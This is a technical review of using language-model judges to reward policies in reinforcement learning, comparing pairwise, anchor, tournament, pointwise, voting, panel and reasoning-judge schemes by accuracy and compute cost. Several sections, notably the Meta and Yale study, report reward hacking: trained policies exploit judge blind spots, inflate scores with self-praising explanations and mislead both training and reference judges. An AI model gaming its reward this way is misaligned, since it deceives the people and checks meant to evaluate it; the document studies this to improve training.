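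The paper claims that anchors reduce the number of judge calls, but in its own experiments they increased it. For m rollouts, comparing all pairs takes m(m−1)/2 calls, which the paper wrongly describes as growing like m log m when it grows quadratically. The paper also notes that using n anchors takes fewer calls only if n is below (m−1)/2. With eight rollouts, that allows at most three anchors, but the experiments used eight, so the anchor scheme made 64 comparisons per prompt while all pairs made 28. The anchor scheme's lead of 0.7 points may come partly from these extra comparisons. With judges of 3 billion parameters, all pairs scored slightly higher, 36.4 against 35.8.

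Yet training with anchors took 2.6 hours less. The likely reason is that the anchors exist before training starts, so the program can judge a rollout as soon as it is finished, without waiting for another. (Writing the anchors took about another hour on 16 GPUs, which the total appears to include.)

Training time is an even poorer measure of the computation that voting needs. Going from 64 to 512 calls per prompt added only 1.2 hours, because eight GPUs each ran a copy of the judge and scoring overlapped with the policy updates. Much of the extra work probably ran when those GPUs would otherwise have been idle. One pass over the 7,500 prompts takes 60,000 judge calls with the baseline and 3.84 million with anchors and votes. At the $0.0003 per pairwise call in the worked example, a developer who pays by the token would spend about $1,150 instead of $18. The added cost would be very small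 for a developer with idle judge GPUs.

The votes added 1.3 to 1.9 points in these runs and in those with the smaller judge. When the policy answered without reasoning, the votes changed the 8-billion-parameter results by only +0.2 points for all pairs and −0.4 for anchors. Part of the all-pairs gain comes from the cycle repair. With the larger judge, removing the repair lowered the result by 1.9 points, more than the 1.3 points that the votes and the repair together added.

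To check whether the schemes scored higher only because they used more calls, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline extra calls. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, majority voting raised the baseline from 31.4 to 32.8, and averaging the probabilities lowered it to 30.1. Both scores were well below the 36.4 for all pairs and 35.8 for anchors. The paper describes the call counts as equal, but the baseline can't match both schemes, because one needs 28 calls and the other 64. Comparing a rollout with several different answers seems to help more than repeating the comparison with the same one. But eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the gain, and with 256 the scores stopped rising or fell slightly.

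*Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also uses fixed reference answers, but selects them to cover a range of quality and ranks them before training. Each rollout is compared with every reference, so a group again needs m × n comparisons, and the reward is the share a rollout wins. The method clearly outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. A range of quality should keep the reward informative for longer, because an improving policy can still lose to the best references.

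Ranking the references could also save calls, because a rollout's place among them can be found by binary search. With eight references, this takes at most four calls per rollout instead of eight. Xu and colleagues use a similar method to add new models to a leaderboard. But one wrong verdict early in the search can put a rollout far from its proper place, whereas if the rollout is compared with all eight references, one wrong verdict changes its share of wins by only one eighth.

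### Tournaments in training

Zhang and colleagues tested five rules on an agent that plans trips with search and map tools. All runs used groups of eight rollouts, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. They measured how often two judges preferred the trained agent's plan to a reference plan. One of these judges was the model that had judged the rollouts in training.

| Rule | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
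|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| One reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss-style | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons. It first compares each rollout with an answer in the group that the policy wrote without random sampling. It then seeds the bracket in the resulting order, pairing the top seed with the lowest. Each rollout's final rank determines its reward, with rewards evenly spaced from 1 for the top rank down to 0 for the last.

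The order of the middle rows is less certain. The test set had 250 tasks, so the gap between double elimination and the seeded knockout amounts to about six tasks. The order also varied by type of task. Double elimination won 33.7% of the comparisons on choosing between means of transport, and the seeded knockout won 22.9%.

Using the saved calls to judge a larger group may be more useful. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the group to 16 rollouts, the seeded knockout needed 30 comparisons, about as many as it takes to compare every pair in a group of eight, and the win rate rose to 41.8%. But the policy has to generate twice as many rollouts, so this is worthwhile only if judging is a large part of the total computation.

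*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses unseeded knockouts and repeats the tournament to deal with unlucky draws. It shuffles the eight rollouts before each tournament and gives a rollout one point for every win. After the last tournament, it rescales the points so that the best rollout gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write research reports using web search, and a 72-billion-parameter judge picked the winners. The scores below were measured after the first pass through the training data.

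| Reward | Calls per prompt | Training hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |

Training with three knockout tournaments scored six points higher than comparing all pairs, with a quarter fewer judge calls. But scores do not rise steadily with the number of tournaments, and each comes from a single training run. After the second pass, the score for three tournaments had fallen to 47.8, while the score for four had risen to 55.0. When a judge not used in training graded the first-pass models, four tournaments scored best and three did little better than one. Random variation between runs could account for much of the difference between the settings.

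The advantage over pointwise scoring is better supported. With that second judge, every knockout setting scored at least 38.6, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. But the advantage may depend on the length of training, since the best pointwise method had caught up with all pairs by the end of the second pass, scoring 50.7 against 50.6 with the training judge.

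The number of calls does not easily explain the hours. One knockout made fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took 48 hours longer, while each additional knockout added only three to five hours. The pointwise count is also too low, since some of the five methods made a separate call for each rubric item. A knockout has to wait for the whole group to finish, and each round for the one before, but these waits are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Developers should therefore time a scheme on their own system before choosing it for its low call count.

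Yang and colleagues also gave the judge four answers at once and had it choose two to advance. For eight rollouts, one such tournament takes three calls, or 0.375 per rollout. It scored 48.8 after the first pass and 53.1 after the second, ahead of all pairs both times. Each call is longer because it contains four answers, but with the text lengths of the worked example, three calls would take 13,500 input tokens per group, compared with 70,000 for all pairs. This looks like the best trade-off between score and compute in the paper, although it too comes from single runs, and repeating this kind of tournament three times gave much worse scores. A prompt with four answers also has 24 possible orders, so swapping once can't balance the positions as it does for a pair.

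### The case for scoring one answer at a time

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, propose going back to pointwise judging, where the number of calls grows only in proportion to the group's size. They argue that a pairwise judge does better on benchmarks because it sees both answers, but loses much of that advantage in training because it can't see the whole group. Their solution is to train a better pointwise judge.

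The judge is trained on 21,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. It writes a critique and a score for each answer several times. It earns +1 for each score of the better answer that is above the median score of the worse answer, and for each score of the worse answer that is below the median score of the better one. It earns −1 for every other score. An earlier version gave higher rewards for larger gaps between the scores, and the judge ended up scoring almost every answer 0 or 10.

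Training raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge on preference benchmarks from 71.8% to 75.1%, and eight votes raised it further to 78.7%. Voting helped partly by breaking ties, since the judge had given both answers the same score in 7–17% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. But eight votes for each of eight rollouts take 64 calls, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair once, so a developer who needs the votes no longer saves any calls.

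Song and colleagues also trained policies with a 7-billion-parameter version and compared them with published results for RRM, a pairwise judge that compares each rollout with four others. For a group of eight, IRPO needs 8 calls and RRM needs 32, which Song and colleagues report as a fourfold saving. With the text lengths of the worked example, the saving would be 5.6-fold, because each pairwise call also includes a second answer. The policy trained with IRPO scored 57.3% on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, compared with 56.4% for RRM, and 43.3% on the science questions of GPQA, compared with 41.0%.

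This is good evidence that a trained pointwise judge can replace a pairwise one when questions have definite answers. The evidence is weaker for reports or travel plans, where both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found large gains from comparison. But the pointwise scores in those two studies came from general-purpose models not trained for scoring, so part of the gains may be due to the untrained judges rather than the pointwise method.

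*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two judges score written descriptions of simulated moon landings and also compare them directly. Both judges were more accurate when comparing, and the gap was wider for the stronger judge. When scoring, that judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs it had to separate were ties. When it ranked a group of descriptions together, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Ranking a group doesn't need a separate call for each pair, so a developer whose pointwise judge gives too many equal scores could try it before running all the pairwise comparisons.

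## What a second order, a second vote and a second judge each remove

A developer can also use judge calls to repeat a comparison with the order reversed, with the same judge again, or with a different judge. Each kind of repetition removes a different error.

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B and prefers A with probability p. The log-odds of this preference are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when the judge is undecided and positive when it leans towards A. A simple model treats the log-odds as a sum:

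log-odds = q ± b + t + c + e

Here q is the true difference in quality between A and B. The position offset b is added when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second. The judge's own taste, t, is the part of its preference for A's style that other judges don't have, and c is the taste that all judges share. The noise, e, changes from call to call. *BayesJudge* estimates position bias with a model that contains q and b. Adding t, c and e extends that model to votes and panels.

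| Method | Position offset b | Own taste t | Shared taste c | Noise e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | full | full | full | full |
| Both orders | cancels | full | full | variance halved |
| n votes in one order | full | full | full | variance divided by n |
| k judges in one order | average of their offsets | variance divided by k | full | variance divided by k |

No method in the table removes a style bias that all the judges share. If every judge favors bullet points, an answer that uses them keeps its bonus when the order is swapped or when votes or judges are added. Judging in both orders therefore makes rewards more accurate but does not help prevent reward hacking through style.

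### Judging in both orders

If the quality difference is 0.5 in favour of A and the position offset is 1.5, ignoring the other terms, the log-odds are 2.0 when A comes first, and the judge prefers A with probability 0.88. When A comes second, the log-odds are −1.0 and the probability is 0.27. Without the offset, the probability would be 0.62 in either order.

Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.5, the true quality difference. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.575, which favours the right answer but is too close to an even chance. Averaging verdicts, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has the same problem, because the expected value of a verdict is the probability of a win.

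For two nearly equal answers, a position-bias offset of 1.5 cuts the judge's response to a small quality difference to 60% of its value without the offset, even after swapping. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, but this doesn't undo the reduction because the randomness in the verdicts doesn't shrink with it.

*BayesJudge* estimated the offsets of three judges by showing them pairs of summaries in both orders. All three favoured the second position. The last two columns below are calculated from those offsets, ignoring ties.

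| Judge | Offset in log-odds | Chance of choosing the second of two equal answers | Response to a small quality difference after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% | 4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes this preference, but the averages hardly respond to small differences in quality. For a judge like this, a better prompt or a different model would help more than a second call.

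A program that can read the probabilities behind the judge's verdict can average log-odds and avoid the loss. It could also estimate the offset once from a sample of swapped pairs and subtract it from the result of every later call, so that each later comparison needs only one call. Using a single estimate works only if the offset is about the same for every pair. Zarei and colleagues found that even the prompt's layout changed the bias, so the developer would have to repeat the estimate whenever the prompt changes.

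### One call in random order

Calling the judge once in a random order gives the same expected reward as calling it in both orders, 0.575 in the example, with half the compute. But the reward is noisier. A single verdict in random order has a variance of 0.244, while the average of one verdict in each order has a variance of 0.075. Averaging two verdicts that each use a random order would give 0.122. Using each order once gives a lower variance because A always comes first in exactly one of the two calls.

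The extra noise matters less when each rollout takes part in many comparisons. Suppose a judge with an offset of 1.5 compares all pairs in a group of eight equally good rollouts. Each rollout should win half of its seven comparisons. With random orders, the standard deviation of its share of wins is 0.19. Judging every pair in both orders lowers this to 0.10 but doubles the number of calls. Arranging the pairs so that every rollout comes first in three or four of its seven comparisons lowers it to 0.15 without extra calls. In the RRC experiments, comparing all pairs and using eight anchors both beat the baseline with random order.

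Random order works badly when each rollout is compared only once, against a reference answer that the whole group shares. If the rollouts and the reference are equally good, a rollout shown first wins 82% of the time and a rollout shown second wins 18%, so the advantages mostly reflect position. Putting every rollout in the same position works better because the position bias then raises or lowers all their chances together, and subtracting the group mean removes most of the effect. The variance of each verdict also falls from 0.25 to 0.15, with no extra compute.

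A fixed position fails when the offset is very large, because all the rollouts win or all lose and the group gives no signal. The method also depends on subtracting a group mean, which some algorithms don't do. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the result of the comparison directly as the advantage, +1 for a win and −1 otherwise, so an offset in favour of the rollouts would reinforce almost everything the policy writes.

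Judging in both orders is most useful in knockout tournaments, because a single wrong verdict can eliminate a good rollout. Zhang and colleagues did this in all their tournaments.

### When the two orders disagree

Counting a disagreement as a tie gives the same reward as averaging the two verdicts: 1 if the rollout wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one, and 0 if it loses in both. In the example, the judge picks the better answer in both orders 24% of the time and the worse answer 9% of the time, and the remaining two thirds are ties. When the verdicts agree, they are right 73% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a single call.

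These ties can remove much of the signal in a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes measuring this loss by the share of pairs within a group that have identical rewards and the share of groups in which every reward is the same. Suppose each of eight rollouts is 0.5 better than a shared reference. With an offset of 1.5, all eight tie in about 4% of groups. With Claude Haiku 4.5's offset, all eight tie in 85% of groups, and the developer has run 16 judge calls for each of those groups.

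Ties discard information contained in the judge's probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to compare answers in both orders, with a tie allowed. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the verdicts was 56.7% accurate on the preference benchmark RewardBench, with ties counting half. Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing the most likely verdict raised accuracy to 73.1%. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 78.1%. When the orders disagreed, the judge often favoured the better answer by a wider probability margin in one order than it favoured the worse answer in the other.

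The gain depends on the judge. GPT-4o, choosing between two options, improved by less than one point on RewardBench. Turning a slight preference into a definite winner also makes the result overconfident. With Llama, this raised the squared error, which penalises confident mistakes most, from 0.240 to 0.265. Using the average probability instead gave about the same accuracy and a lower squared error of 0.222. GRPO accepts fractional rewards, so a program with access to the probabilities can use them directly. This helps less with judges that reason before answering, because their probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1.

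### More votes from the same judge

Repeating a call in the same order averages out only the noise, and taking a majority vote can make the effect of the offset worse. In the example, when A comes second, its chance of winning is 0.27 with a single call but 0.12 with a majority of five. Averaged over both orders, A's chance of winning falls from 0.575 to 0.555, even though the judge makes five times as many calls. A program that collects several votes should therefore divide them between the two orders.

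A repeated call needs less compute than a swapped one because the server can reuse the whole cached prompt. In the worked example, it uses a third of the operations of a swapped call but costs about 70% as much.

Several teams have tested how much voting improves judges they trained themselves. Jia and colleagues built a judge with 32 billion parameters for Chinese creative writing. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters to reason before giving a verdict. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge for reasoning problems. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Rubric-ARM, which writes a rubric for each request and uses it to compare the answers.

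| Judge | Test | Votes | Accuracy with one vote | Accuracy with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | Cultural and creative writing | 8 | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Writing-Zero | Everyday messages and posts | 8 | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| Rubric-ARM | Average of ten benchmarks | 5 | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| J1, 8 billion | PPE, a large preference benchmark | 32 | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| J1, 70 billion | PPE | 32 | 69.6% | 70.4% |
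| J4R | JudgeBench, correct in both orders | 30 | 56.9% | 64.9% |

Most of the gains are between one and three points. J4R's gain is larger partly because its test counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, so noise in either verdict can make the pair count as wrong. J4R's accuracy was 62.0% with four votes, 64.1% with nine and 64.9% with thirty, so the last 21 votes added only 0.8 points. The model predicts this because extra votes can't remove the judge's tastes.

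Jia and colleagues also tested votes in training. Their usual reward comes from one comparison with a randomly chosen rollout from the same group. In a second run, the judge voted twice and a rollout had to win both times. The policy from the second run scored 8.35 instead of 8.29 on the WritingBench benchmark and 3.86 instead of 3.84 on the team's own test set. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the second run needed twice as many judge calls. Eight votes also brought only small gains in the RRC experiments.

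Small gains in accuracy on fixed pairs may also say little about a judge's value in training. Jia and colleagues' scalar reward model, trained on far more data, was right on 64.7% of the creative-writing pairs, seven points more than their pairwise judge. But the policy trained on the scalar model's rewards scored only 2.83 on the team's test set, compared with 3.84 for the policy trained with the judge. It had learned to add long explanations of how well its text met the request, about seven times as long as those of the other policy. (The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not deserve all the credit.)

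### More judges

A panel reduces the judges' own tastes as well as the noise. Suppose each judge's errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

variance of one judge × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

The correlation ρ is the share of the error variance that the judges have in common. Adding judges shrinks the unshared variance towards zero but leaves the shared variance unchanged. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging three judges leaves 73% of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 60%. The same holds for repeated votes from one judge, but ρ is higher because the votes also share that judge's own preferences.

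Researchers often express the result as the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable, which is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Three recent papers estimate this number for real panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies ten open-weight judges on several datasets, including preference pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests nine judges on a labelling task with known answers. The last column of the table applies the formula to a panel of three.

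| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Variance left with three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 | 47% |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 57% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 59% |

The correlations between judges' errors are lower than 0.6, so a panel of three removes between 41% and 53% of the error variance for three times the calls. Further judges add little; at a correlation of 0.39, going from three judges to nine lowers the remaining error variance only from 59% to 46%.

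Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. A panel of three would therefore retain 69% of the error variance if all the judges came from one family, and 56% if each came from a different one. A new prompt for the same model added little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

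These shared errors can follow a pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of the confusions on those items, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items. If a panel like this gave the rewards, a policy could learn the pattern, and the judges' agreement would make the wrong labels look reliable.

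A panel should therefore work better against self-preference than against style bias. If one of three judges belongs to the policy's model family, its preference for familiar text counts for only a third of the reward. But four of the five judges Soumik tested clearly preferred markdown, so a panel drawn from them would usually prefer it too. Position bias doesn't reliably average out either. *BayesJudge* suggests that opposing position biases can cancel out across judges, but its own three judges all favour the second answer. A panel of all three, shown the answers in one fixed order, would have an average offset of about −2.

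*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), an early paper on panels, reported that several smaller judges from different families did better than one large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel cost less because its judges were smaller. Three judges, each with a tenth of the large judge's active parameters, need 30% of its operations. A developer who already uses one small judge would triple the judging compute by moving to a panel of three, and the measured correlations suggest that three judges are worth only about two independent ones.

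All of these measurements come from evaluation, and the effect of training a policy on a panel's rewards appears to be largely untested. When a group of rollouts already needs many comparisons, the developer could assign each pair to one randomly chosen panel member instead of all three. Each rollout would then be scored by several judges, whose individual biases would partly average out, with the same number of calls as a single judge. This would not work with one comparison per rollout, because the reward would then depend on which judge was chosen.

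### Judges trained to ignore the order

Training a judge to give the same verdict in both orders uses extra compute once, during training, instead of at every comparison. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge called J1 by reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs in which the better answer was known, with both orders of each pair in the same batch. They rewarded one version of the judge for each correct verdict and another only when it was correct in both orders.

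With the stricter reward, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7% for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE's questions with checkable answers. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, by at least three percentage points. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders hardly changed, from 58.8% to 58.3%.

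A developer who calls the judge once, in random order, gets exactly that average accuracy. When the verdict depends on the order, randomizing it turns the error into noise that averages out over several comparisons. A judge that is wrong in both orders makes the same error every time, and experiments by Yue and Vance suggest that such errors do more damage in training.

J4R's training method links the two orders more directly. For each of 10,000 training pairs, the judge writes 32 verdicts, 16 in each order. For each verdict, the program adds two advantages, one calculated relative to all 32 verdicts and one relative to the 16 in the same order. Suppose the judge is right in 14 of 16 attempts when the better answer comes first but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. A correct verdict then gets an advantage of about 1.3 in the first order and 2.6 in the second, so the judge learns most from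 the order it usually gets wrong.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter judge | Training time | Same choice in both orders | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| One order per pair, balanced over the dataset | 1 | 73.4% | 52.0% |
| Both orders as separate examples | 2 | 77.7% | 51.7% |
| J4R's method, first advantage only | 1 | 69.4% | 49.1% |
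| J4R's full method | 1 | 81.1% | 56.9% |

These results are from JudgeBench, and training times are relative to that of J4R, whose method gives the most consistent judge without taking longer to train. But if a pair that the judge gets right in only one order counts as half right, single-call accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 19.7% to 24.3%. On the J4R team's own, larger benchmark, single-call accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. Of the verdicts that stopped depending on the order, a little over 60% favored the better answer.

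The training makes a second call less useful, since that call would now change 19% of verdicts instead of 31%. In a long run, the training may also save more compute than it uses. One pass over J4R's training pairs produces 320,000 verdicts, and generating a verdict and training on it takes about four times the operations of an ordinary call, so the pass uses as much compute as about 1.3 million calls. In the worked example, judging all pairs in a second order adds 3.5 million calls per million rollouts. However, the specialised training made the judge worse on other tasks, with its score on HHH, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, falling from 83.3 to 77.8.

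A pointwise judge avoids the problem of order. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs, rewarding it when it scored the better answer higher. At 8 billion parameters, it ranked 53.8% of the PPE pairs correctly, which they report as a clear advantage over the 43.9% that the pairwise judge got right in both orders. Most of that gap disappears if ties and verdicts that change with the order get half credit, since both judges then score about 58%. The pointwise judge is therefore about as accurate as the pairwise judge on this test, but it uses only one short call per rollout.

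Jia and colleagues corrected position bias while training their pairwise judge. Their training data contained every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. If the judge chooses the first answer more often than that in a batch, the program gives less weight to correct verdicts for the first answer and more to correct verdicts for the second. If it chooses the first answer 60 times in a batch of 100, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2. Training without the weights had already moved the average close to 50%, and the weights reduced the swings from batch to batch. A judge can choose the first answer half the time and still change its verdict on many pairs when the order is reversed, as long as the changes balance out.

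Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers while training Rubric-ARM. They tested it and several other judges on six benchmarks, with the answers in the original order and with every pair reversed. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, RRM-7B, a smaller version of a pairwise reasoning judge, was 75.8% accurate in one order and 29.6% in the other. With random orders, it was 51.0% accurate, hardly better than chance. Reversing the order changed RRM-7B's accuracy by an average of 22.1 points over the six benchmarks, and Rubric-ARM's by 1.3.

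Similar accuracy in both orders doesn't prove that a judge's individual verdicts stay the same. Before J1's training, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 54.7% of PPE's checkable questions in one order and 54.1% in the other, yet it changed its verdict on 44% of them. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, a biased judge gains as much accuracy as it loses when the order changes. PPE-IFEval is a more convincing test, because RRM-7B's accuracy there differed by 46 points between the two orders, which could only happen if the better answer was usually in the same position. Rubric-ARM's accuracy on the same test changed by less than one point when the order was reversed.

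Even so, when Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM to train a policy, the judge compared each rollout with a reference answer in both orders, and the reward was the average of the two verdicts. The policy's average score on instruction-following and preference benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for a policy trained with another reasoning judge. They did not report a run with only one order, so it is unclear whether the second call was worth the extra compute.

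## Judges that reason before they answer

A developer can let a judge write more in each call instead of calling it more often. A reasoning judge may generate as much text about a rollout as the policy wrote in it, whereas a scalar reward model generates no text.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Meta and Yale, 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The table uses these lengths in the worked example, with one pointwise call per rollout.

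| Reasoning tokens | Judge-to-policy ratio | Seconds per call on an otherwise idle GPU | Price per million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scalar model) | 0.38 | 0.02 | $60 |
| 43 | 0.39 | 0.2 | $69 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 1.0 | $100 |
| 982 | 0.62 | 4.7 | $256 |

The longest reasoning takes 61% more operations than the shortest, but it costs 3.7 times as much and occupies an otherwise idle GPU for about twenty times as long. It still costs less than judging all pairs in one order without reasoning, which would take 3.5 times as many operations as the 982-token pointwise call and cost $350.

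### How the Meta and Yale study worked

Most tests of reasoning judges use fixed sets of answers. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on the judge's scores. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct by definition. It scored about 164,000 answers, and Qwen3 models then learned to reproduce the scores.

The non-reasoning students, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning students, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's. This second stage mainly reduced the share of malformed verdicts, from 5–10% to under 1%.

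Each student then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. During training, both the student and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts outside the training set. If a policy is only exploiting the student's errors, the student's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall.

The policy trained on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and the reasoning judge had another four machines to itself. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, which makes 3,840 GPU-hours for the policy and the same again for the judge. Training a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, or 10–20% of the total for one policy run. (This leaves out the reference judge's own work.)

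The reported batch size of 1,024, with eight samples per prompt, could count either rollouts or prompts. If it counts rollouts, a run needs 1,200 × 1,024 judge calls, or about 1.23 million. If it counts prompts, a run needs eight times as many, or about 9.83 million. The larger number seems more likely, because with 1.23 million calls of 982 tokens, each judge GPU would have averaged only 87 tokens per second. An A100 can usually generate tokens faster than that for a single call, and servers normally run many calls at once. At the worked example's prices, 9.83 million calls would cost about $2,500.

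### Which judges held up in training

The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set, alongside the reference judge's scores for the policies at the end of training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
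| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled, 43 tokens | 79.9 | Mostly low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, distilled at high effort | 85.9 | High |
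| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled, 982 tokens | 89.3 | High |

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning student ended up exploiting it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With a larger student, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with a 14-billion-parameter student. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy did not prevent the fall either.

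Rubrics did not prevent exploitation either, although the reference judge wrote a separate one for each prompt. The 14-billion-parameter student with rubrics had the highest agreement with the reference judge in the table, but policies still learned to exploit it. A distilled reasoning student with 4 billion parameters had lower agreement, yet the policies trained with it received high scores from the reference judge, so choosing a judge by its agreement on a fixed test set would have led to the wrong choice.

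Learning from the reference judge's reasoning made the difference. Two 4-billion-parameter students differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had learned from the written reasoning led to high scores. The students trained by reinforcement learning alone also reasoned before scoring, but the policies trained against them failed in the same way as those trained against non-reasoning students.

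The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Policies exploited the 43-token judge more severely than the 200-token judge, and on average neither judge's policies matched those trained with the 982-token judge. Reference scores still fell for policies trained with the smallest reasoning student, which had 1.7 billion parameters, though less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters, which compared each rollout with all the others in its group. The reasoning version agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. Training with them showed the same difference as with pointwise judges. But a pairwise run took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they didn't pursue the approach on a larger scale.

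### What the high scores mean

The policies with high reference scores had learned to write answers that mislead both the training judge and the reference judge. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading more than 100 of the answers, all of which showed the same behaviour. They rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times but could not prevent it.

A different judge, GPT-4.1, also failed to detect the problem on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter model that started from Llama 3.1, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

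The experiment therefore shows that long, distilled reasoning increased agreement with the reference judge, but not that the policies' answers improved. For a developer paying for nearly a thousand extra tokens per rollout, that limitation matters as much as the high scores.

It also changes the likely explanation for why distillation worked. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning gives the student more detailed supervision than scores alone. But a student that learns to reason like its teacher may also acquire the teacher's blind spots, and a policy that exploits those will score well with both. A student trained without the teacher's reasoning would have different blind spots, and exploiting them would not earn a high score from the teacher. If so, the distilled judges may have been just as easy to exploit, but the reference judge would not have detected it.

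A developer should therefore not rely on the teacher to check a policy trained with its student. The reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden rise like this is a good reason to stop and have people read the answers.

### Does reasoning reduce the judge's biases?

In Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the comparison is between the same small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the average accuracy over the four parts of RewardBench was:

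| Method | Operations relative to a plain verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 1.0 | 79.1% |
| With a rubric | 1.3 | 84.0% |
| With a reference answer | 1.4 | 85.3% |
| With reasoning | 1.8 | 89.7% |
| Three plain verdicts combined | 3.0 | 80.0% |
| With seven worked examples | 8.2 | 83.6% |

Reasoning added more than ten points, while three votes added less than one and took more operations. The comparison somewhat overstates the compute needed for worked examples, because a server can cache them if they are the same in every call. Rubrics scored higher than reasoning on safety questions, at 95.3% against 87.7%.

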